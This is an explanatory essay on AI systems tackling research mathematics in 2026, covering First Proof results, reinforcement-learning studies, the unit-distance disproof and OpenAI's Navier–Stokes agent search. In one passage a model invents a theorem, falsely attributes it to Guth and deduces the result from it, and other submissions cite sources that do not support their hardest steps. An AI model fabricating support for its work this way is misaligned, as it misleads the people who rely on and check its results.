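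ProofCouncil's best proof concerned an equation for heat flow with random noise and an abrupt push whenever the temperature crosses zero. The question was whether such a system can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The proof used a different approach from the human one and established a stronger result along the way. All three referees called it essentially flawless. They said the novelty was in one estimate, which used a known tool in an unfamiliar way, and described the rest as classical.

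These proofs show that models can do more than recall, but they are hard to describe as new ideas of Dirichlet's kind. In February 2026 Hairer said that he hadn't yet seen a plausible example of a language model producing a really new idea or concept (*These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, The Indian Express, 2026). Another mathematician told Scientific American that the correct AI proofs he had seen had the flavour of 19th-century mathematics. The later rounds don't settle whether models can produce new concepts, because lemmas with proofs of a few pages rarely need one.

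The amount of human effort behind a problem was a poor guide to whether the models would solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four or five months of serious work into the project behind their June problem, yet two systems produced flawless proofs. Larry Guth needed about two weeks, at a third of his working time, for a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, but no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the result from it.

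That failure was an extreme case of a common one. Referees found that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but treated the hardest step too briefly, sometimes citing a source that didn't support it. Citations had improved by October, but referees still judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten submissions.

The choice of problems lowers the scores in one way and raises them in another. Each June problem entered the test only after several public models had failed on it, which excluded the easy ones. But every problem was also well-posed, had a fairly short proof, and came from someone who already knew it could be solved, none of which a mathematician can count on in the middle of a project.

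### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might only make the model use the ones it learned in pretraining more often. If the second is true, a more careful version of the claim that models only recombine what they have learned would still hold.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each many attempts per problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had enough attempts.

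Training can make a model far more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose an untrained model solves each of 100 problems on 1% of attempts, while the trained version solves 60 of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the untrained model solves one on average and the trained model 54. With 500 attempts per problem, the untrained model solves about 99 and the trained model 60.

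Yue and colleagues found this crossover in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They also found that, before reinforcement learning, the models already gave reasonable probability to the lines of reasoning they produced after it. They concluded that reinforcement learning had not taken the models beyond what they could already do, but that training on a stronger model's solutions could extend their abilities.

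One objection is that some correct answers may be guesses. An AIME answer has only 1,000 possible values, so a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. A model that reasons badly but guesses sensibly would do better. Yue and colleagues read some of the rarest correct solutions by hand and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems they checked, so guessing doesn't explain all the correct answers. But Wen and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft, counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were right, and found that the trained models then stayed ahead even with many attempts.

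Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original never solved, even with the most attempts they tried. Polu and colleagues had found something similar on a small scale in 2022 with their graded inequalities.

The same process may have occurred on research problems in the February round of First Proof. OpenAI's model, still in training when the questions came out, first solved numbers 9 and 10, the two that public models could also solve. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including number 6 and, two days later, number 4. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody reported giving the earlier version thousands of attempts at number 4, and staff were meanwhile learning which strategies to suggest.

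The disagreement matters less for the original argument than it might seem. A model that samples its text at random gives almost every possible proof some probability. If training raises a proof's probability from one in a billion to one in ten, the model could technically have produced it before training, but no one would ever have seen it. A policy needs this higher probability of good steps to search a large space. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

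The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found matters more in practice. A research problem may need an approach that training has made less likely, and a model that tries the same few strategies every time gains little from extra attempts.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

The other half of the popular claim is that models do well on memorised and clearly structured tasks. If the size of the search were the main obstacle, models should be most dependable on tasks that require almost no search.

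A fact that few people write down can be harder for a model than a calculation, because the model has little chance to learn the fact in pretraining and no way to work it out. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) put everyday questions to 30 models in several languages. All 30 got the same 362 questions wrong, or 4.2% of the set. One asked for the colour of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer, which anybody holding the bottle can answer without reasoning. None of the mathematics questions in the set were among the 362.

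## How often models solve open problems in mathematics, and at what cost

An open problem normally has no published solution for a model to reproduce, but the model's training data may still contain every method needed to solve it. Three results from 2026 differ in how much the models seem to have added to those methods.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

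Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. Two grid points are √65 apart if one is 1 step across and 8 up from the other, or 4 across and 7 up, because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. A point far from the edge has 16 others at that distance, counting every direction. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1.

The number 65 is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another such prime doubles the number of neighbours, so 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32 and 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 gives 64. But the grid has to be large enough to contain points that far apart, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

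On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The best known upper bound, from 1984, is of order n^(4/3), so the answer is still unknown.

The model's main idea was to reverse what Erdős had done. The points of the grid can stand for Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and the choice between these two factors is what doubles the number of neighbours. Erdős kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more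 factors. The argument then has three steps:

1. Each number in one of these systems corresponds to f points at once, one in each of f copies of the plane. The model used systems in which a number that is one unit from zero in one copy is one unit from zero in all of them.
2. The many ways of combining the factors fall into a limited number of classes, so some class contains a lot of them. Comparing the members of that class produces many numbers that are one unit from zero.
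3. Take all the numbers of a suitable kind in a bounded region and look at just one copy of the plane. Adding a number from step 2 moves a point exactly one unit, usually onto another point of the set.

The set has at most A^f points, and twice its number of pairs is at least B^f, where B is greater than A. If A were 100 and B were 110, the number of pairs would grow at least as fast as n^1.02. It is difficult to keep A and B fixed as f increases, because the numbers in larger number systems tend to be more thinly spread. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964 provides an infinite sequence of systems where this doesn't happen.

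OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, then published a shorter, human-verified version, along with their opinions of it, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They found the original proof valid but more complicated than necessary. It used several fixed primes, and Sawin noticed that one is enough. Their example with the prime 101 improves on the exponent 1 by only about 6 × 10^-38, but any fixed improvement refutes the conjecture.

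### How new was the idea?

The nine mathematicians agreed that the result was impressive but disagreed about how original it was. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time, if anyone had had a reason to assemble such a group. Most of the ingredients were already in print, and the model's paper did not cite some closely related work.

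Sawin explained why the idea was easy to miss. The method gives exactly Erdős's old bound within any single number system, however large, so someone who tried a few larger systems would see no improvement and probably stop. The gain appears only if the system grows with the number of points. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from varying number systems and had thought of letting them grow, but he considered this a frightening approach that often fails.

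Most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove the conjecture. Morrison points out in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* that mathematicians had proved a matching bound for typical alternative ways of measuring distance, which made the conjecture look true. According to Shankar, the model spent a large majority of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample. It moved quickly through ideas from many fields, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

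Timothy Gowers suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, he thought three hints would help a lot: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try a sequence of growing number systems while keeping the primes bounded. Similarly, in an experiment by Hasan and colleagues, a 25-word hint removed most of the difficulty of an Olympiad problem. A solver with the right few ideas has to consider very little of the infinite space of possible arrangements.

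Gowers would have recommended the paper to *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. He was still relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because a counterexample might come from trying many things and getting lucky, while he expected a proof to need a major new idea. By August other mathematicians had built on the construction. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues that disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

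### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a list of equations that each link two unknowns, such as x − y = 3, with arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find. You can guess a value for x and use the equations to work out y, then the next unknown, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, you can try the next value of x.

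If 1% of the equations are wrong, a long chain of deductions will almost certainly use a wrong one, and nothing marks it as wrong. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, on a large enough clock, it is NP-hard to distinguish a list where 99% of the equations can be true at once from one where at most 1% can, and that the same holds for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so it has no fast algorithm unless P equals NP.

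The Unique Games Conjecture matters because of its consequences for optimisation problems, such as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. It has similar consequences for many other optimisation problems.

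A proof must translate every instance of some known hard problem into a list of equations. Nearly all the equations must be able to hold at once if the instance has a solution, and hardly any if it doesn't. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker version, in which only half the equations hold when the instance has a solution. No one had since managed to raise that share from half to nearly all.

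OpenAI released a proof of the full conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a version that Lean can check. In *The Mathocalypse*, a post quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. He reported her opinion that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction. This is one specialist's early judgement, but she knew the failed approaches well. If she is right, the proof is much harder to describe as recombination than the unit-distance result, whose ingredients specialists could trace to earlier papers.

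### A formula with no shortcut

The determinant of a square matrix, or table of numbers, is a sum of products that each contain one number from every row and column. Half of the products have a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum with only plus signs. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, but a computer can find its determinant with fewer than 3,000 multiplications and divisions. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so the program can turn every entry below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the diagonal entries. That step can change the permanent, so the shortcut doesn't work there, and the best known general method takes roughly twice as many steps with each extra row.

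In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that this difference is unavoidable. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas a computer can evaluate using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. VNP also includes formulas like the permanent, which add up an enormous number of simple terms. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is that some formulas in VNP are not in VP. It is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but proving it wouldn't settle P versus NP.

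A proof of Valiant's conjecture has to rule out every possible sequence of operations, including ones nobody has thought of, so it can't consist of a single object, as a counterexample can. Progress had been slow before August 2026, when an OpenAI model proved that formulas for the permanent need a size of order at least n⁴/log n. That is still below n⁴, and the conjecture requires a bound that eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

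On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof of such a bound, and OpenAI published another about six hours later. The proofs differ in approach and in some of their parts, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорыв после 47 лет поисков*. One of the hard formulas in Anthropic's proof comes from the problem of touring every city on a map exactly once (Xataka's *La IA ha encontrado nuevas pistas para uno de los grandes problemas*). Such a formula has one term for each possible tour, so 20 cities give 19 × 18 × … × 1 terms, or about 10^17. The theorem is that no rearrangement makes the calculation manageable as the number of cities grows.

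Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the late-November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers that can extend in more than two directions. When a calculation such as matrix multiplication is written as a tensor, its complexity becomes a question about the tensor's geometric properties. Root.cz takes the shared framework as a sign that models are creating general tools as well as solving separate problems.

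Both companies supplied Lean proofs. Anthropic's proof also passed three independently written checking programs, although no human mathematician had read it through when the company released it. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented and said a decade's worth of mathematics seemed to have taken a few days. Varun Kanade of Oxford thought the work might bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but that a solution would probably need new approaches. Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

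The result also bears on Gowers's relief in May. He found it hard to imagine a model proving by luck a theorem that rules out every possible shortcut, and two companies' models proved one six months later.

Other famous problems were solved in the same weeks. On November 20, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model, in papers dated December 4, constructed exotic four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

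### Ten results for $2,000

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Each solved, or made substantial progress on, a problem that had been open for at least ten years. They included new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups, and the lower bound for the permanent. The results also covered three of Erdős's numbered problems.

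The checking was fairly thorough. Quartz (2026) reported that the release consisted of a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten results, with no steps left unproved. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the files list twelve main formal statements, so a mathematician need only read those twelve to check that Lean proved the right thing. OpenAI marked the statements "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed them.

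The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, or an average of $200 per result. OpenAI's page gives the $2,000 as the total, though Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each result. Even $2,000 per result would be far less than a mathematician's monthly salary.

But the $200 figure covers only successful attempts. Willison noted that OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success. If failures cost as much as successes, each result would cost $2,000 at a success rate of one in ten, or $200,000 at one in 1,000. The $200 figure also excludes the cost of training the model, formalising the proofs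 and preparing the manuscripts, which people did with the model's help.

### What 372 out of 4,000 means

OpenAI said it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. In October it released 722 manuscripts from this work, sorted into 372 families. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The prompt told the model to fully solve the problem even if it was considered open. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that, on average, a result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

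Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but it is unclear whether this is the share of problems the model solved. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The Hindustan Times (2026) counted all 372 as solved problems. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* described them as complete or partial proofs, and Dent also reported a mixture of solutions and progress. None of these reports counts complete and partial solutions separately, so 9.3% is best taken as the share of problems on which the model produced something worth publishing.

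Reports of how many results have Lean proofs also differ, mainly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 719 | manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three | – |
| 372 | families of related results | 9.3% of the problems tried |
| about 300 | manuscripts whose main result has a Lean proof | 42% of the manuscripts |
| 127 | solved problems with Lean code, according to the Hindustan Times | 34% of the families, 3.2% of the problems tried |

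Counting only computer-checked results gives about 3% instead of 9%. The rest are not necessarily wrong. OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs, but that some of the unformalised results might have problems. It had revised 14 manuscripts early on to correct or clarify them, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

A result that looks like partial progress can also soon turn out to be a full solution. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method, and before October the best known method had an exponent of about 2.37. The October release lowered it to 2.25, which looked like partial progress because most experts had expected the true value to be 2. In November OpenAI proved that the exponent cannot go below 2.25, so the October method already had the best possible exponent.

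The Riemann hypothesis had a similar history. It states that certain zeros of a function lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians could previously exclude these zeros only from a region that narrows with height. In October OpenAI's model excluded them from a strip of fixed width, which thezvi's sources considered worthy of a Fields Medal on its own. Alpöge announced the proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later. The October result was one of the exceptions to the single-prompt procedure, and people edited its write-up.

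### What the percentage leaves out

OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and the success rate depends heavily on that choice. Suppose 1,000 of them were obscure problems that few people had tried and 3,000 were well known. A model would produce 372 solutions if it solved 30% of the obscure problems and 2.4% of the well-known ones, or if it solved 9.3% of each kind.

The list of results fits the second possibility better. By one ranking, which thezvi attributes to Proof of Atlas, the release covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Such rankings are subjective, but the results include well-known problems such as the Unique Games Conjecture.

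OpenAI also didn't publish which problems the model failed on. With that list, mathematicians could check, for example, whether the model did badly in fields with little existing theory or on problems that need very long proofs. They could also see how often it produced a convincing but false proof. Discussing the unit-distance result in May, Wood warned that it will often be easier for AI to persuade people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

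Failed attempts also use computing power. If every attempt used three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing power, the 4,000 attempts used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. The true figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI gave the average only for attempts that produced results, and a model may stop early on some problems and run for a long time on others. Even 32 hours is a small amount of computing for a problem that had been open for decades.

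The percentage may also understate what the model can do. OpenAI mostly used one agent, while its work on the Navier–Stokes equations used thousands. Companies also don't publish every success. In late November, Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major results on cryptography, according to Axios. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some cryptography in use and were withholding the methods.

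The percentage also doesn't measure how much human work a proof relied on. The unit-distance proof needed the theorem from 1964 and later work on number systems, just as human mathematicians' proofs depend on earlier work. A field with many such theorems gives a model more to combine, so the same model might solve many problems there and almost none in a younger field. The 9% is therefore not a fixed chance that applies to any open problem.

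This rate is also hard to compare with a human one, because no mathematician has seriously attempted 4,000 open problems in a few weeks. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit-distance result, noted that people choose a small number of questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results had come from working through entire lists.

### Repeating the results with public models

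Outsiders can check a Lean proof without access to the OpenAI model that found it. But because OpenAI hasn't released the model, they can't rerun it to confirm that it needed only a single prompt, three hours of computing and no human help. Readers have to trust the company on those claims unless a public model can do the same.

Public models have found solutions to open problems in several cases. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use, to reproduce the unit-distance result soon after it was announced. The article argues that OpenAI therefore hadn't shown its new model to be better than the old one, since the company might just have been the first to try hard enough. That is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it also strengthens the case against the popular claim that research mathematics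 is still out of reach for language models. If the existing public model could already find the counterexample, the problem had been within reach for some time without anyone knowing.

A second case is the construction of a non-sofic group. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate its multiplication as closely as one likes. Every group mathematicians had checked was sofic, and whether a non-sofic group exists was a central open question until Astra constructed one. The public models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable also proved that such groups exist, according to thezvi.

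Replications after an announcement are easier than first discoveries because whoever runs the model knows that the problem has a solution and whether to ask for a proof or a counterexample. For the unit-distance problem, this information was the first of Gowers's three hints. He thought it was more helpful than its short length suggested, because almost everyone believed the conjecture. These replications are good evidence that public models can carry out such proofs, but weaker evidence that they would have found them unprompted.

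Results that came before an announcement avoid this problem. One user, quoted by thezvi, reported that agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved some of the problems in the October release and posted the solutions online. Days before that release, Meta announced that its model Muse Spark had helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the mathematicians used the model through its ordinary chat window. Because they were co-authors, the papers are evidence that a public model is useful in research, but not that it can work alone.

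### Lists fixed in advance

A fairer success rate requires someone other than the developer to choose the problems before the models try them. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. The list is public, so a company can't quietly drop the problems its model fails on.

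Epoch AI later drew up a fixed list of 68 unsolved Erdős problems. It acknowledges that its sorting of the problems is coarse, but the standard is high. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website tracking Erdős's problems, estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved only about three to five problems of comparable quality.

Most of these problems need a proof, so Epoch AI used Lean to check the proofs. This makes the test harder, because a model could find a correct proof and still fail if it couldn't formalise all the background. In one case, an 18-page proof corresponded to 1.2 million lines of Lean.

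If a model solved six of the 68, its success rate would be about the same as the 9% from October. But anyone could look up the other 62, see how much work people had already done on them, and give them to the next model.

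## The search that produced the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised its agents, what it gave them to start with and how much text they wrote. This makes it more informative than a hit rate, which doesn't show how a model gets through a huge space of possible steps.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. Engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft, weather and blood flow. The prize problem concerns a three-dimensional fluid that can't be compressed and whose motion starts out smooth, without jumps or kinks. The question is whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Real fluids can't do this, so the equations would stop describing them at a blowup. A fluid's own motion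 can concentrate speed in a small region, but viscosity, its internal friction, tends to spread the speed out. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but not that these solutions stay smooth.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem. It has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D state that a fluid can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern one that repeats in identical boxes.

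### A route through an outside force

When a force is allowed, a solver can write down any incompressible flow and calculate the force that would produce it, and the equations then hold automatically. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth even at the moment when the speed becomes infinite.

An example with a single number u shows why this is hard but not hopeless. Suppose u must grow as 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If the rate of change of u equals the force, the force has to be 1/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite. But if the rate of change equals u² plus the force, the force can be zero, because the u² term supplies all the growth. The fluid equations contain a term similar to u², since a moving fluid carries its own momentum along. A blowup with a smooth force has to get almost all its growth from that term.

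Most specialists took a different route. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a cylinder of fluid whose two halves spun in opposite directions. The fluid seemed to blow up under the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Hou and Jiajie Chen later proved such a blowup by bounding every numerical error. But the cylinder's wall may cause the blowup, and the prize problem has no walls.

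Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead constructed blowups without computers, using what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade" of layers, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains the strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). Each stage adds a small wave, much finer than the ones before it. The existing flow amplifies this wave exponentially, so that it dominates shortly before the blowup, in time to amplify the next wave. Each stage also leaves a small error in the equations, which the outside force absorbs.

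By 2023 the pair had a blowup for the Euler equations, but the errors added up to a rough force, and the prize requires a smooth one. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up their approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement. He worked with Alpöge and used several language models. On August 15, 2026, they obtained an Euler blowup with a smooth force. Tao thought extending the result to Navier–Stokes looked "very feasible" in the near future.

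### A vortex that shrinks and speeds up

The flow in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts at rest. A smooth force sets it moving and forms a column of spinning fluid. Near the middle of the column, fluid spirals inwards and flows out along the axis in both directions. Moving inwards makes it spin faster, as skaters do when they pull in their arms. The column shrinks in every direction, but its width shrinks slightly faster than its height, so it becomes increasingly slender.

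When the time left before the blowup falls by a factor of a million, the column's radius shrinks by a factor of about 1,000, its volume shrinks by a factor of about a billion, and its top speeds grow by a factor of slightly more than 1,000. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed, so the column's energy falls by a factor of between 660 and 1,000. Its speed can therefore become infinite without requiring infinite energy.

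The column alone is not a solution, because it doesn't join smoothly to the calmer fluid outside. Sustaining the flow in a ring-shaped zone around the column would take a force that becomes infinite. The proof fills this zone with short bursts of ripples. An exponentially small outside force starts each burst, and the surrounding flow makes it grow until viscosity damps it.

The ripples' velocities average to zero around the ring, but the ripples still carry spin outwards, because fluid moving outwards spins slightly faster than its surroundings and fluid moving inwards spins slightly slower. The proof combines two families of ripples so that the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the force. Further corrections remove the remaining infinite terms, leaving a force that stays smooth through the moment of the blowup.

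Other mathematicians soon used the vortex as a component. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) took an arbitrary smooth flow, made a small patch of it still, and put a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution in that patch. The two motions don't interact, so every smooth flow has another flow close to it that blows up.

### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI began training a new model on August 28, 2026. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set the model to work on all the open ones, along with a few other important problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could message other agents in their group.

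Different groups of agents received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that solutions stay smooth while others looked for a blowup. OpenAI didn't need to know which side was right, because it could pay for agents to work on both.

The company also set some easier problems. One was whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours.

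Their proof, in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, also builds a flow in stages, each amplifying the next. Suppose the added waves start with sizes of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, but grow until the velocity changes 10, 100, 1,000 and so on times as sharply from point to point. The starting sizes add up to 1/9, so the initial flow can be smooth, while the sharpness grows without limit. If the stages last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on, infinitely many fit into one second. There was no outside force to absorb the errors, so the agents also had to correct every stage until it solved the equations exactly.

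The Euler proof convinced OpenAI's researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof, with around 10,000 agents running at once, had received such guidance.

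The agents reached the solution on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started. If the Euler agents started at the same time, the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler proof for only about the last 38 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean proof, which differs in places from the argument in the paper.

### Thirteen million tokens per agent

OpenAI reports that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. Divided among 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens each, as much text as about 100 long novels, and 270 messages each. Agents wrote an average of 48,000 tokens for each message they sent, so they did most of their work separately. (These averages are rough, because the totals may include other groups and the number of agents probably changed over time.)

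| | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 130 billion | 300 billion |
| Messages sent | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Price at GPT-6 Astra's public rate | $6.5 million | $15 million |

The $15 million is Willison's estimate, and the $6.5 million comes from applying the same rate to the Navier–Stokes tokens. OpenAI may have paid a quite different amount, since the model was internal. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Noam Brown called it a "very expensive process" but said such costs tend to fall as systems become more efficient (The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). At $6.5 million, the proof cost more than 3,000 times as much as the tokens for all ten results that OpenAI published in August.

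According to The Week's *Proof*, Sophia Chen wrote in Wired that OpenAI "approached the proof with brute force". That is fair if brute force means using far more computing power than any mathematician could afford. In discussions of search, though, it usually means going through the possibilities until one works, which the agents can't have done. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 130 billion tokens would be enough to write every possible two-token text but only about 0.004% of the three-token ones.

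At around 1,000 tokens per page, the agents wrote the equivalent of nearly 800,000 copies of the 166-page paper. That is a huge amount of work by human standards, but far too little for the search to succeed without a good policy for choosing what to try. The agents could also build on what others had found.

It is unclear how much each part of the arrangement mattered, because OpenAI reported no comparison run with fewer agents, without the Euler proof or without shared findings. The Euler agents needed at most 5,000 hours of combined running time. If 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for only the last 38 hours, they used 380,000 hours, at least 76 times as much. That might mean Navier–Stokes was much harder, or that OpenAI used more agents than it needed.

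### What people contributed

People chose the problem, partly because of the rumours. A rumour that somebody has solved a famous problem contains no mathematics, but it suggests that the problem can now be solved. OpenAI's researchers also picked the Euler equations as a stepping stone, a natural choice for anyone who knows the field. After the Euler proof, they decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and give up most of the work on other Millennium problems. An outside mathematician might have advised the same, but the agents didn't make the decision.

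The prompts and the transfer of findings are harder to classify. Codex consolidated the findings, but people decided when to use it and sent the results to other groups. The head of a large research group does roughly the same when two students don't know that their work overlaps. OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone supplying a step of the proof, so the design of the vortex and ripples, and the estimates that make them work, seem to be the agents' own.

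The agents also had access to the published literature. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists earlier work on several parts of its proof, including how waves change as a flow carries them, when a spinning flow becomes unstable, and how to use ripples to produce a chosen stress. The Euler paper notes that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also used one layer to amplify a finer one, but the Navier–Stokes paper's section on previous work doesn't mention them. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's work relied heavily on theirs, and Fefferman called the two of them the heroes of the story.

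The proof therefore combines many existing methods in a new and very difficult way. It is a strong counterexample to the claim that models can't find a long proof in a large space. It is weaker evidence that models can choose a line of research, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years showing that an outside force was worth trying when few others were interested.

### The dispute over credit

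Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their forced Euler result late on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had wanted more time to improve the write-up, but word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had then adopted their method, according to Scientific American. Hardly anyone else was trying to solve the prize problem with a smooth force, and he didn't believe that a model would find that approach within days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's tools for their drafts. Buckmaster said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data, and that he was not accusing anyone.

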